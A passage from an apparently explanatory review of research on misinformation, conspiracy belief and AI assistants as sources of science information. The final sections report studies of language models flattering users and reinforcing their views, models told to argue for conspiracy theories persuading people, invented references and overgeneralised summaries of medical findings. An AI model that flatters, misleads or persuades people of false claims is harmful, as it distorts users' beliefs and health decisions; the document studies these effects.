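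Both sides could be partly right. Suppose, using made-up numbers, that among people who distrust health agencies, 40% refuse a vaccine if they have seen false claims about it and 30% refuse if they haven't. Among people who trust the agencies, 5% refuse either way. In this example, the false claims cause some refusals and are not just a symptom of distrust. But among distrustful people who have seen the claims, removing them would cut the refusal rate by 10 percentage points, while restoring trust would cut it by 35.

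Evidence on the effects of misinformation is limited. *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, concludes from experiments that misinformation has a small average effect on people's intentions. Experiments rarely follow people for long or measure what they go on to do. Tay and colleagues cite a study that comes closer to measuring behaviour, using the more or less random differences in channel positions between towns' cable systems. It found that exposure to unreliable news, in this case on Fox News, reduced social distancing early in the pandemic. This is good evidence that a misleading source can change behaviour, but the source was television, not a personalised feed.

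A better test would show the heaviest consumers of misinformation less of it for many months, then compare their vaccination records with those of similar people whose feeds had not been changed. If Altay and Mercier are right, the two groups should have similar records, because people who lose one reason for refusing will find another. If Tay and colleagues are right, more people in the treated group should get vaccinated. Only platforms could run this test at the necessary scale, and they have been restricting researchers' access. Kurek and colleagues could not count how many people followed the CDC because X cut back its data tools during their study.

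Nearly all of this evidence comes from the United States and Western Europe. Budak and colleagues expect people elsewhere to see more false content, because platforms do less to control it there. In 2020, only 13% of the hours Facebook spent finding, labelling and removing false or misleading content went to countries outside the United States.

### Doubting true reports

A 2025 meta-analysis by Jan Pfänder and Sacha Altay found that people erred more, on average, by doubting true news than by believing false news. It covered studies in which about 194,000 participants in 40 countries judged whether news was true. Participants rated true news as more accurate than false news by a wide margin of 1.12 standard deviations, but they were better at recognising false news as false than true news as true, by 0.32 standard deviations.

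That imbalance may be a different size in everyday life. Being asked to look for fake news makes people suspicious, and participants usually see as many false headlines as true ones, a far higher share than in most people's news. Researchers also choose the headlines, and people easily doubt true headlines that are surprising.

One reason to expect too much doubt outside experiments as well is a survey, cited by Budak and colleagues, in which Americans estimated that 65% of the news they see on social media is misinformation. Suppose true reports look convincing twice as often as false ones. By Bayes' rule, a convincing report then doubles a reader's odds that it is true. Someone who thinks that 6% of news is false starts at odds of 94 to 6 and ends at 188 to 6, a probability of 97%. Someone who thinks that 65% is false starts at 35 to 65 and ends at 70 to 65, a probability of 52%.

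Scientific topics may be harder to judge than politics. Bertolotti, Catellani and colleagues (2026), in *Susceptibility to misinformation as a function of motivated reasoning and news topic*, gave 3,025 Italians six headlines each, on a topic chosen at random. Participants sorted 73% of headlines correctly for the war in Ukraine, 70% for climate change and 67% for vaccinations, when guessing would give 50%. The gaps are small, and the war was prominent in the news during the 2024 survey. The overall score is a poor measure of how well Italians judge news in general, because the researchers chose headlines that were neither too easy nor too hard.

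The survey also tested for signs of motivated reasoning, the tendency to judge information by whether it suits one's existing beliefs or wishes. Right-leaning participants judged somewhat fewer headlines correctly, especially on vaccinations. The strongest predictor of lower scores was science-related populism, the view that ordinary people's common sense is a better guide than an academic elite. Each additional point on a seven-point scale of this attitude was associated with about 0.25 fewer correct answers out of six. Conspiracy mentality, a general readiness to suspect secret plots, was a weaker predictor.

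Motivated reasoning could explain these patterns, but they would also appear if people who distrust scientists weighed the headlines fairly, as Ann did with the agency's announcement.

### Warnings and lessons that lower belief in true news

Some attempts to fight misinformation make people doubt accurate news too. Katherine Clayton and colleagues found in a 2020 American study that a general warning about misleading articles also made true headlines seem less accurate. In 2024 Emma Hoes and colleagues reported experiments with about 6,000 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation all reduced belief in both false and true claims.

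Researchers have tried to allow for this by measuring discernment, the difference between how much people believe true items and how much they believe false ones. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation*, a review of lessons that teach people to recognise manipulation in advance, favours discernment over ratings of false items alone, because a lesson may make all items seem less credible. But a lesson can raise discernment and still leave people wrong more often. The table illustrates this with invented figures for a person who judges 100 reports.

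| | Before the lesson | After the lesson |
|---|---|---|
| Believes true reports | 70% | 68% |
| Believes false reports | 30% | 20% |
| Discernment | 40 points | 48 points |
| Mistakes if 50 reports are true and 50 false | 30 | 26 |
| Mistakes if 95 reports are true and 5 false | 30 | 31.4 |

In an experiment with equal numbers of true and false headlines, the lesson appears to work. When only 5% of the reports people see are false, it prevents 0.5 mistakes about false reports but adds 1.9 about true ones. With these figures, the lesson reduces total mistakes only for people who see more than about 17% false reports, so it would suit people who see a lot of misinformation better than the general public.

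Altay and others use the same arithmetic to propose putting more effort into raising trust in reliable news. In the 95-to-5 diet, getting the person to believe 72% of true reports instead of 70% would prevent 1.9 mistakes, while ending all belief in false reports would prevent 1.5. But some mistakes do more harm than others. Believing in a fake cancer cure can kill someone, while doubting an accurate story about a film festival harms nobody. Doubting an accurate report that a vaccine is safe can be as dangerous as believing a false report that it isn't. The proposal also doesn't account for true reports that cause harm, as the *Tribune* headline did.

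Doubt about all news is scepticism like Elena's rather than relativism like David's. Elena might call all six of the Italian headlines fake because she thinks every source lies. David has no such reason to distrust the sources, because he thinks a report he rejects could still be true for somebody else. A low rating for true news is therefore not a sign of relativism.

A sceptic and a relativist would also need different things to change their minds. Elena might start to believe a newspaper or a health agency if the claims she could check kept turning out to be right, which is the kind of track record Goldman recommends. The same record would not move David, because he doesn't think the agency was wrong for other people.

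## Whether conspiracy belief is growing and how firmly it is held

In *Have beliefs in conspiracy theories increased over time?*, Uscinski, Enders and colleagues (2022) compared old polls with new ones and found little sign that belief in conspiracy theories had grown. Most Americans think these theories are spreading. In polls the paper cites, 73% said that conspiracy theories were "out of control", and about 77% blamed social media and the internet for the perceived increase.

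### What counts as a conspiracy theory

Uscinski and colleagues define a conspiracy theory as an explanation that blames an event mainly on a small group of powerful people working in secret, for their own benefit and against the common good. The relevant experts must also not have judged the explanation likely to be true. This condition matters because some plots are real. *Dead and Alive*, by Wood, Douglas and Sutton, gives the example of Watergate, the burglary of the Democratic National Committee's offices. The claim that President Nixon was involved sounded outlandish at first but turned out to be true.

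Under this definition, the suspicion about Nixon stopped being a conspiracy theory once investigators confirmed it. The definition keeps proven plots out of the surveys, but it also lets experts decide which suspicions count, and people who distrust the experts won't accept their decisions. Philosophers called particularists think we should judge each theory on its own evidence. According to *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, they still have reasons to doubt some theories, such as "mature" ones, the philosopher Brian Keeley's term for theories that persist for years without gaining any support. They deny that such flaws discredit conspiracy theories as a class.

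People who believe a conspiracy theory may not see it as one. *Call it a conspiracy* reports experiments in which the more people believed a conspiracy theory, the less likely they were to recognise it as one, but only when they answered quickly.

A person can believe one conspiracy theory, such as that the CIA killed President Kennedy, without suspecting plots in general. To measure the general tendency, Uscinski and colleagues ask people how far they agree with four statements that don't mention a particular plot, such as "Much of our lives are being controlled by plots hatched in secret places". They average the answers, which range from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). In May 2021, the most suspicious third of Americans believed about 14 specific theories, compared with about four for the least suspicious third.

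### How wording inflates agreement

Researchers invented a theory that the American government was requiring a new type of light bulb because its light made people more obedient. In polls, 11% of Americans agreed with it in 2011 and 12% in 2021. The theory never spread among the public, so hardly any of these people could have believed it before they were polled. Some may have found it plausible on the spot, and others probably agreed without much thought. In the same month of 2021, 10% agreed that Bill Gates was behind the pandemic, no more than agreed with the invented theory.

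Some people tend to agree with whatever a survey question asserts, a habit called acquiescence bias. The political scientists Seth Hill and Margaret Roberts estimated in 2023 that it inflates the measured share of people with conspiracy beliefs by up to 50%, so a poll might report 30% when the true share is 20%. It also exaggerates the link between general suspicion and belief in specific theories, because a person who agrees with everything will score high on both.

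Researchers can check whether people are simply agreeing with every statement by reversing a question. Wood and colleagues asked British students whether Princess Diana's death was an accident, as well as whether various people had killed her. Students who blamed a rogue cell in the secret service mostly denied that her death was an accident, so they weren't just agreeing with everything.

Broadly worded survey questions also raise estimates of conspiracy belief. In May 2021, 6% of Americans said they believed in QAnon, a theory about Donald Trump's secret battle against sex traffickers in the government. But 44% agreed that a "deep state" operates inside the government secretly and without oversight, a statement that someone who merely distrusts the intelligence agencies might also accept.

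### Trends since the 1960s

Wording is less of a problem when pollsters repeat a question exactly. Uscinski and colleagues repeated 37 questions from earlier American polls, the oldest from 1966. Six beliefs had become significantly more common, 15 had become less common, and 16 had not changed significantly. The median change was a fall of 1 percentage point. The table gives some examples.

| Belief | Earlier poll | Later poll |
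|---|---|---|
| More than one person was responsible for Kennedy's assassination | 50% (1966) | 56% (2021) |
| The government faked the moon landings | 6% (1995) | 10% (2021) |
| Officials are hiding contact with aliens | 23% (2019) | 33% (2020) |
| US officials planned the attacks of 11 September 2001 | 19% (2011) | 19% (2021) |
| Global warming is a hoax | 37% (2013) | 19% (2021) |
| A larger conspiracy killed Martin Luther King | 59% (1981) | 33% (2021) |
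| Ronald Reagan's campaign made a deal with Iran to delay a hostage release | 43% (1991) | 12% (2021) |

Several of the largest falls in belief concern events that many people have forgotten. Few Americans in 2021 will have had a view about a hostage deal in 1980, and forgetting a theory doesn't make a person more trusting. New theories could also replace old ones, though Uscinski and colleagues found that newer theories start with less support. But the early polls asked about only a few theories, mostly famous ones such as those about assassinations, so this comparison probably makes the past look more conspiratorial than it was.

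Theories that people expected to spread are a better test. In March 2020, 31% of Americans thought powerful people had deliberately created and released the coronavirus, and 29% thought so in May 2021. The share who thought somebody was using the virus to install tracking devices in people's bodies fell from 18% in June 2020 to 12% in May 2021. Belief in QAnon went from 5% in 2019 to 6%, a difference that could be due to chance. But belief in one related claim, that reports exaggerated the number of COVID-19 deaths, rose from 29% to 36%.

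General suspicion is another good test because the questions that measure it don't go out of date. The average score on the four statements rose by 0.17 points between 2012 and 2016, but by 2021 it was slightly below its 2012 level. Pollsters also asked which of nine groups, such as corporations, the government and labour unions, were likely to be secretly working against everyone else. Americans picked 2.56 groups on average in 2012 and 2.70 in 2020, again a difference that could be due to chance.

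The European evidence covers only two years. YouGov asked about six conspiracy theories in Germany, Great Britain, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Sweden in 2016 and 2018. Belief fell significantly in seven of 35 comparisons and rose significantly in one, from 1% to 3% for Holocaust denial in Sweden.

Uscinski and colleagues point out that people who become more suspicious may stop answering polls, which would hide an increase. They think this is unlikely because scores for general suspicion have stayed steady, but those scores come from polls too. The series also stop in 2021, so they don't cover any change since then. Belief can also be steady but still common. In both March and October 2020, 35% of Americans agreed that a single group secretly rules the world.

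### How often people change their minds

A steady national figure doesn't show that individuals keep their beliefs. If 20% of people believe a theory, and each year a tenth of them give it up while one in 40 of the others takes it up, the figure stays at 20%. To detect these changes, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly.

The psychologist Matt Williams and colleagues surveyed about 500 Australians and New Zealanders monthly for six months in 2021. Respondents occasionally changed their minds about conspiracy theories. The study was too short to show whether people give up such beliefs over a decade.

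*Still very much dead and alive* (Miani, Cruz and Lewandowsky, 2026) reviews other panel studies, which suggest that belief and general suspicion reinforce each other. Suspicious people are more likely to take up specific theories later, and people who take up a theory tend to become more suspicious in general and to believe more theories.

### Social media use

People who often use social media and get their news there are more likely to believe some conspiracy theories. Adam Enders, Joseph Uscinski and colleagues found in two studies published together in 2021 that this link was stronger among people who already tended to see plots behind events.

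Suppose, with made-up numbers, that unsuspicious people believe two of 20 conspiracy theories however much they use social media, while suspicious people believe seven if they use it little and ten if they use it a lot. Heavy users will then believe more theories on average, but only because of the suspicious people among them.

This pattern is clear, but it doesn't show what causes what. Feeds may persuade suspicious people of conspiracy theories, or suspicious people may go online to look for theories they already find attractive. Social media may also have made them suspicious in the first place. Surveys that measure suspicion and social media use at the same time can't rule this out, and the panel studies show that suspicion can change.

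The trend data make it unlikely that social media has made people much more suspicious on average. Americans' use of social media grew greatly between 2012 and 2021, but their average suspicion did not. Social media could still have had a large effect if something else reduced suspicion by the same amount. Averages can also hide big changes in a few people. If social media moved 1% of the population up by 2 points on the 5-point scale, the national average would rise by only 0.02.

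### Believing two theories that cannot both be true

If conspiracy believers accepted two incompatible accounts of the same event, that could be a sign of relativism, because they may no longer think there is one true account. Wood and colleagues reported evidence of such contradictory beliefs in 2012. Among 137 British students, those who more strongly believed that Princess Diana had faked her own death also more strongly believed that business enemies of her companion's family had killed her. Among 102 other students, belief that Osama bin Laden was already dead before American forces raided his compound was correlated with belief that he was still alive.

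Wood and colleagues attributed this to a suspicion that the authorities are hiding something, which makes any rival to the official story more credible. The link between the two bin Laden theories disappeared once the researchers controlled for belief in a cover-up.

A simpler explanation is that people may reject both theories to different degrees. A positive correlation only means that people who rate one theory higher also tend to rate the other higher. Suppose ten students think Diana died in a car accident and rate both theories 1 out of 7, while two less certain students both rate the first theory 3 and the second 2. The correlation is perfect, although nobody believes either theory. In the 2012 study, the average rating for the theory that Diana faked her death was only 1.52 out of 7.

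van Prooijen, Wahring and colleagues (2023), in *Just Dead, Not Alive*, tested this explanation with 7,641 people in Britain, the Netherlands and the United States. They asked people whether they accepted the official account of each event, and calculated the correlations separately. A correlation of 1 is a perfect match, 0 means no link, and a negative figure means that people who believe one theory more tend to believe the other less.

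| Group | Average correlation between incompatible theories |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.40 |
| People who accept the official account | 0.43 |
| People who reject it | −0.13 |
| People who reject it, when the theories disagree about whether someone died | −0.25 |

On average, fewer than 3% of participants agreed with both theories in a pair, so the positive link came mainly from people who believed neither.

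Miani and colleagues accept this criticism of the correlations but still think that strong believers are often inconsistent. They treat each answer as a probability. If two theories can't both be true, their probabilities can't add up to more than 100%, so a person who is 80% sure that someone murdered Diana can be at most 20% sure that she is alive. They reanalysed eight studies with 8,590 participants, including the studies by van Prooijen and colleagues, and found that 58% of people with a strong tendency to conspiracy belief broke this rule at least once, compared with 11% of the others.

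The 58% is much higher than the 3% partly because the new test is stricter. On a five-point scale, Miani and colleagues count "strongly agree" as 100%, "agree" as 75%, the middle answer as 50% and "disagree" as 25%. Someone who strongly agrees that Jeffrey Epstein was murdered in prison and disagrees that he bought his way out totals 125% and counts as inconsistent, though most people would see nothing wrong with those two answers.

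But a second experiment avoided this problem by asking 469 Americans for percentages directly. They read about invented events, such as the disappearance of a politician's daughter on a skiing trip. More suspicious people were more likely to give two rival plots probabilities that added up to more than 100%, for instance that her father had hidden her to misuse public money and that she had escaped from forced labour. They were no more likely to do this with two rival accidents, such as a fall from a cliff and an avalanche. So the inconsistency is real, even if 58% overstates how common it is.

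Holding inconsistent beliefs does not make someone a relativist about truth. A relativist would say that Diana is dead for one person and alive for another. Someone who gives both theories too much probability has misjudged what happened in the one world everyone shares, like a gambler who is nearly sure that each of two horses will win the same race.

Lukić, Žeželj and Stanković (2019), in *How (Ir)rational Is it to Believe in Contradictory Conspiracy Theories?*, interviewed Serbian participants who had given contradictory answers. As Miani and colleagues describe the interviews, participants weighed the theories as possibilities rather than accepting both. Participants also often focused on what the two theories had in common, such as distrust of the authorities, and played down the details that clashed, which a relativist would not need to do.

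People also tend to see a conspiracy theory as more factual the more they believe it. Brotherton and Son (2021), in *Metacognitive Labeling of Contentious Claims*, asked participants to rate how far various claims were fact and how far they were opinion. On average, participants placed conspiracy theories between the two, but the more they agreed with a theory, the more they rated it as fact (a correlation of 0.27) and the less they rated it as opinion (−0.12). These correlations are weak, but they count against the idea that believers regard their theories as personal truths. However, some studies that measure relativism directly with questionnaires do find a link with conspiracy belief.

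### Arguing with an AI model

Many psychologists thought that evidence did little to change conspiracy believers' minds, because the beliefs met emotional needs or because believers treated any counterevidence as part of the plot. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, suspected that the evidence believers usually saw was too general to persuade them. In their experiments, people described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them, then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, a language model instructed to argue against the theory. A control group talked to the model about something else.

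Belief, measured from 0 to 100, fell by about 20% of its starting level, so a person who started at 80 would end at about 64 and still lean towards the theory. Belief was still lower two months later, and it also fell among people with deeply held beliefs. Of the model's claims that a professional fact-checker checked, 99.2% were rated true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*.

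*Science* later published an expression of concern about the article. Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* explained that the researchers had applied their rules for excluding participants inconsistently. According to the notice quoted in Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, a reanalysis gave results of similar size. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues released corrected data covering 2,044 people, and the fall in belief was still about 20%.

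Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, used only two rounds of messages. Belief in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or 12%, and other poorly supported beliefs, such as pseudoscience, fell by 5 points. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, chose theories about COVID-19 because only about 8% of the conversations in the original study had been about health, compared with 15% about Kennedy's assassination. Belief fell by 7 points among those who talked to the AI model, and about 12% of them moved from believing the theory to doubting it. In the control group, belief rose by less than 1 point.

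Studies disagree about whether it matters who seems to be speaking. Boissin and colleagues told some participants that they were talking to an expert, and this made no difference. They attributed the fall in belief to the facts. *Just the facts*, an experiment with eight versions of the conversation, also found that most of the changes did not remove the effect. But in the study by Ballot and colleagues, belief fell by about 13 points when participants thought they were talking to a human, almost twice as much as when they knew it was an AI model. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. The researchers suggest that people care more about the source when the subject is their health, or have become warier of AI. They also left out 87 people who doubted that the human was real, which may have made the two groups less comparable.

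Conversations with an AI model can also reduce belief in new conspiracy theories. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026) describes experiments in the days after the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in 2024 and the assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk in 2025. Conversations about the theories reduced belief more than an unrelated conversation or a fact sheet did, but only some of the analyses found lower belief in other theories one to two months later. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues extended the method to antisemitism, a much older prejudice.

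These results come from people who agreed to discuss their beliefs for a study. In the experiment by Boissin and colleagues, more than 40% of participants dropped out, and people annoyed by the model may have been among the first to leave. Some who stayed may have lowered their ratings because they could see what the researchers wanted, but this is less likely to explain a difference that lasts two months.

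The experiments are good evidence that many believers are not dogmatic. They also suggest that believers share some standards of evidence with everyone else, since facts about an event changed what they thought had happened. A trial in which other people took the vaccine would give David, who thinks it is harmful for him and safe for others, no reason to change his mind. But no researcher has reported asking the participants whether people who disagree with them are mistaken, so the experiments test relativism only indirectly.

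People who respond to arguments can also be persuaded of something false. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026) describes the same kind of conversation with people who were unsure about a theory, but the researchers told some of the models to argue for it. These models could also persuade people, and the researchers had to correct the false claims in a second conversation.

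### Defending more than one way of knowing

Experiments and surveys rarely let people explain in their own words what they think about truth. Harambam, Grusauskaite and de Wildt (2022), in *Poly-truth, or the limits of pluralism*, analysed 522 reader comments on a May 2020 interview with Harambam about whether public debate should include conspiracy theorists. The interview appeared on NU.nl, the largest online news platform in the Netherlands. The researchers coined "poly-truth" for the view that several kinds of people and several ways of knowing deserve a hearing.

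The commenters did not have to say whether they believed any conspiracy theory, so their comments are evidence of how the public argues about such theories rather than of what believers think. They were also self-selected, since they cared enough about the subject to write.

Many defenders of conspiracy theorists appealed to facts. They mentioned the Tuskegee study, in which American health officials left Black men with syphilis untreated, and the false claim that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Others argued that scientists adjust their work to please their funders. Like Clara's, these are reasons to distrust particular authorities, and they rest on the assumption that those authorities concealed or distorted the truth. One commenter wrote that in a crisis "nobody holds the truth", which is closer to Elena's scepticism.

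The comments nearest to relativism were about feelings and experience. One reader asked why people need proof before they take something seriously, when "you can also feel something, right?" Others praised intuition, common sense or street wisdom as sources that scientists overlook. Thinking that intuition can reveal facts that science misses adds a way of finding the truth, but it doesn't imply that there is more than one truth. These readers would be epistemic relativists only if they also thought that nothing makes a trial a better guide than a feeling when the two conflict. The reader who asked about feelings called science limited but important, and went on to ask whether something we can't measure is therefore "not true".

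## AI assistants as a source of scientific information

An AI assistant is a chatbot or AI search tool that writes answers to users' questions. A feed ranks other people's posts and usually shows who wrote each one, whereas an assistant combines many sources into a single text. An assistant also covers only what the user asks about, so someone who never asks about a vaccine will learn nothing about it from the assistant.

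### What a single answer leaves out

Hardwig's layperson relied on someone who had done the research. An AI assistant has done none, so its user relies on scientists who are several steps away. Coeckelbergh (2025), in *AI and Epistemic Agency*, describes the philosopher Ori Freiman's view that beliefs formed from an assistant's answers are a separate category. On this view, they don't rest on a person's testimony, and they differ from instrument readings because the answers come in ordinary language.

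Goldman's checks on experts are harder to apply to an AI assistant's answer. The user sees an argument, but often not the credentials, funding or track record of the people behind it, or whether other experts disagree. Doctors keep several diagnoses open while they investigate, but language models "collapse prematurely into single answers", according to a study quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

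Links to sources help only if the sources are real and support the answer. Times Higher Education's *New chatbot ‘outperforms PhDs on literature reviews’* describes a study in *Nature* in which general-purpose language models invented 78% to 98% of the titles in their reference lists. Even when the papers existed, most of their abstracts did not support the claims they were cited for. OpenScholar, a system that draws on 45 million scientific papers, did much better.

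### Use and trust

AP-NORC found that 11% of American adults used chatbots daily in 2026, up from 6% in 2024, and that use of AI search results rose from 7% to 15%. Many of the questions are about health. Pew Research Center (2026) surveyed 1,919 American chatbot users in June. Half had used chatbots to work out what was causing symptoms, 44% to learn about treatments, 39% to understand lab results and 29% to help decide whether to see a doctor. KFF (2026), a health policy organisation, found that 29% of all adults use AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier and just below the 31% who use social media.

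Many people use AI assistants without trusting them. In AP-NORC's survey, 49% had little or no confidence that information from chatbots or AI search is reliable. The Star's *Why many Americans are turning to AI for health advice* (2026) reports that among people Gallup surveyed who had recently used AI for health information, about a third trusted its accuracy, 34% distrusted it and 33% did neither.

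KFF also found that people who use AI or social media for health information every week are more likely to believe vaccine myths. So are people without a health care provider they trust. Since some people turn to chatbots because they can't afford or get an appointment, the lack of a doctor may explain part of the link between weekly use and belief in these myths.

### The same answer for everyone

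The philosopher Dan Williams argues that assistants could repair some of the damage that social media did to shared knowledge. A few companies train their models on much the same text, so millions of people may get similar answers that are close to expert opinion. In *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?*, Roper (2026) quotes him calling language models "a technocratising force" that moves influence back towards experts.

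The Financial Times journalist John Burn-Murdoch tested the idea in March 2026 with survey data on political beliefs. He found that all the major chatbots nudged people away from extreme positions, although Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, leaned to the centre-right. James Rosen-Birch objected in UnHerd (2026) that the "people" were language models playing users, and that Burn-Murdoch had assumed how far they would move. Burn-Murdoch averaged each user's opinion with the chatbot's answer, giving the answer a weight of 20%.

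That assumption goes a long way towards producing the result, because averaging means that:

new gap between two people = 0.8 × old gap + 0.2 × gap between the answers they get

Suppose Ann's approval of a vaccine is 20 out of 100 and Ben's is 80. If an assistant gives them both an answer worth 70, and each moves a fifth of the way towards it, Ann moves to 30 and Ben to 78, so the gap shrinks from 60 to 48. If it gives Ann an answer worth 40 and Ben one worth 80, the gap still shrinks, to 56. The gap would grow only if Ben's answer were more than 60 points above Ann's. Burn-Murdoch's analysis is therefore evidence that chatbots' answers vary less than people's opinions do, but not of how much real people change their minds.

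Other studies also find that answers vary fairly little. *ConsistencyAI* (2025) compared the facts that models gave to users from different demographic groups. Average consistency ranged across topics from about 0.82 to 0.92, where 1 means the same content for everyone. It was lower for politically contested topics such as immigration and crime than for public health statistics and long-term environmental trends.

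A model can also give conflicting answers when the same person asks the same question twice. *Security and Privacy Prompts in the Wild* (2026) put 270 questions about computer security to five models, ten times each. The share of questions with consistent answers ranged from 89.6% for Qwen 3 to 97.4% for Llama 4. Small models are less consistent, giving the same answer to exam questions only 50% to 80% of the time in *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs* (2025).

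The most relevant test for trust in science is whether models back away from the scientific consensus when the user doubts it. Cheon (2026), in *Robust for the Wrong Reasons*, collected 135,000 answers about climate change, vaccines and evolution from three small open models, varying how sceptical the user sounded. None of the models started to present settled science as one view among several. On climate change, Llama's answers to strongly sceptical users contained nearly three times as much language asserting the consensus as its answers to neutral users.

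The result was weaker on vaccines, where Llama's rebuttals of myths became slightly less firm when the user was sceptical. As the user grew more sceptical about climate change over five rounds, its statements of fact also weakened, while its rebuttals of myths grew stronger. Cheon mostly counted phrases, which is a rough measure of a model's position. People also mainly use much larger models than those Cheon tested.

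Agreement among assistants is also weaker evidence than it looks. If five assistants learned from the same articles, their five answers may be worth little more than one, as in Goldman's example of a guru whose followers repeat his views. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) warns of "manufactured consensus" and notes that most larger models lean slightly to the left. A conservative who already feels that scientists are on the other side politically may feel the same about assistants.

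### Errors that many people share

If many people rely on similar models, they will share the models' mistakes as well as the facts. According to CIDRAP's *AI chatbots provide poor answers to medical questions half the time*, researchers asked five chatbots 50 questions each in February 2025 about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Experts rated half of the answers problematic, including nearly 20% highly problematic. The chatbots did best on vaccines and cancer, where about a quarter of the answers were problematic, and worst on nutrition and athletic performance, according to ScienceAlert. The questions were designed to strain the chatbots, and the models are now old, so the study probably overstates how often people get bad answers today.

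A subtler error is to make a careful finding sound more general than it is. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 summaries by ten models with the original texts. They checked whether the summaries dropped the limits on whom a result applies to, changed a result from the past tense to the present, or turned a finding into a recommendation. For example, a trial found that weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. One summary called the drug an effective and safe treatment option for them.

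The table shows how many summaries of 100 medical abstracts contained a generalised conclusion. Only 20 of the abstracts themselves did.

| Model | Plain request for a summary | Request to avoid inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89 | 93 |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65 | 80 |
| DeepSeek | 46 | 87 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31 | 24 |

The often-quoted figure of 73% is the worst result in the study, and comes from subtracting 20 from Llama's 93. Asking the models for accuracy made most of them worse. Claude models stayed closest to the originals, so the problem is not inevitable.

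Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full articles with summaries by human experts, and reported that the models' were nearly five times as likely to overgeneralise. That figure, 4.85, is an odds ratio, which exaggerates the difference in likelihood when the outcome is common. If 40% of the human summaries contained a generalised conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 76% of the models' summaries did, which is less than twice as many. Some of the changes are also harmless, such as writing that coffee "does not" cause extra heartbeats instead of "did not".

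The serious cases could damage trust in scientists who did nothing wrong. Suppose Ann reads that a trial found a drug safe for young people, but the trial included no children under ten, and a later trial finds that the drug harms them. She may conclude that scientists keep changing their minds, although the first paper never made the claim she read. Nobody has measured how often this happens.

### Answers that fit the user

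The argument that AI assistants divide people starts with sycophancy, the tendency of language models to agree with or flatter users. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, found that 11 models approved of users' actions 49% more often than other people did. If people sided with a user 40% of the time, for example, the models would do so about 60% of the time. In experiments with 2,405 people, one conversation with a sycophantic model made participants less willing to take responsibility in a conflict. These were questions about personal behaviour, where there is often no settled answer for a model to give.

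Many assistants store a profile of the user from past chats, and this personalisation can make them more sycophantic. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, gave 38 American students a chatbot for two weeks, then used their conversations to generate new answers from several models. With a memory profile, overly agreeable personal advice rose by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT-4.1 Mini, but did not change significantly for GPT-5.1. Explanations of political topics matched users' views more closely only when the model had guessed those views correctly.

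In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) sent 3,298 messages from invented users to 14 models and counted only inappropriate agreement, such as endorsing a false claim. Placing a matching user profile just before the message raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. The researchers worked at Meta, which has an interest in personalised assistants, but the finding goes against that interest.

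People could also choose an assistant for its politics, as they choose a newspaper, or build their own. *Large language models eroding science understanding* (2026) used a version of ChatGPT 5.1 that had no internet access and drew on a set of uploaded documents to answer questions about a constant in physics. The same method would let an anti-vaccine group offer an assistant that answers from the group's own documents. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots instructed to argue from a political position shifted attitudes among 336 participants, though people with extreme views sometimes became more attached to those views when the chatbot disagreed.

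### What conversations do to opinions

Sycophantic answers don't necessarily push people apart. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, gave 1,500 people ten tasks each from a set of 30, including investment choices, forecasts and questions about public policy. Participants said which way they were leaning, either chatted with an AI model or did not, and then decided. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for a person's initial leaning than against it, but it still narrowed the gap between people who leaned in opposite directions by 0.22 standard deviations. It also made decisions more accurate on tasks that had a correct answer. Of 249 experts surveyed, 82.3% had expected the gap to widen.

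Conlon and Schwardmann then made the chatbot much more sycophantic than typical commercial models. People converged less, but they did not end up significantly further apart than people who had no chat.

Their explanation is that people allow for flattery. By Bayes' rule, an assistant's agreement should not make someone surer of their view if they know it would have agreed either way. Sycophancy therefore misleads people who underestimate it. United Nations University describes a mathematical model in which even a perfectly rational user can become steadily more confident in a false belief, but such a model shows only that this is possible.

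Experiments on heated political topics are less reassuring. Steve Rathje and colleagues report three, with 3,285 participants, in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. In the first, 1,083 Americans either discussed gun control with an ordinary chatbot, a sycophantic one or a disagreeable one that challenged them, or talked about cats and dogs (Hedrih, 2026, *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*). Sycophantic chatbots made people's attitudes more extreme and more certain, mainly by presenting one-sided facts, while disagreeable ones made them less extreme and less certain. Participants saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased, so they were not allowing for flattery. According to Conlon and Schwardmann's account of the study, the ordinary chatbots had no effect on political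 attitudes.

For plain factual questions about well-studied science, the evidence suggests that mainstream AI assistants bring people's views closer together. Their answers vary little between users, they rarely abandon the scientific consensus when a user doubts it, and the AI conversations that reduced conspiracy belief did so with facts. The evidence is weaker for subjects such as nutrition, where the assistants' answers are less reliable.

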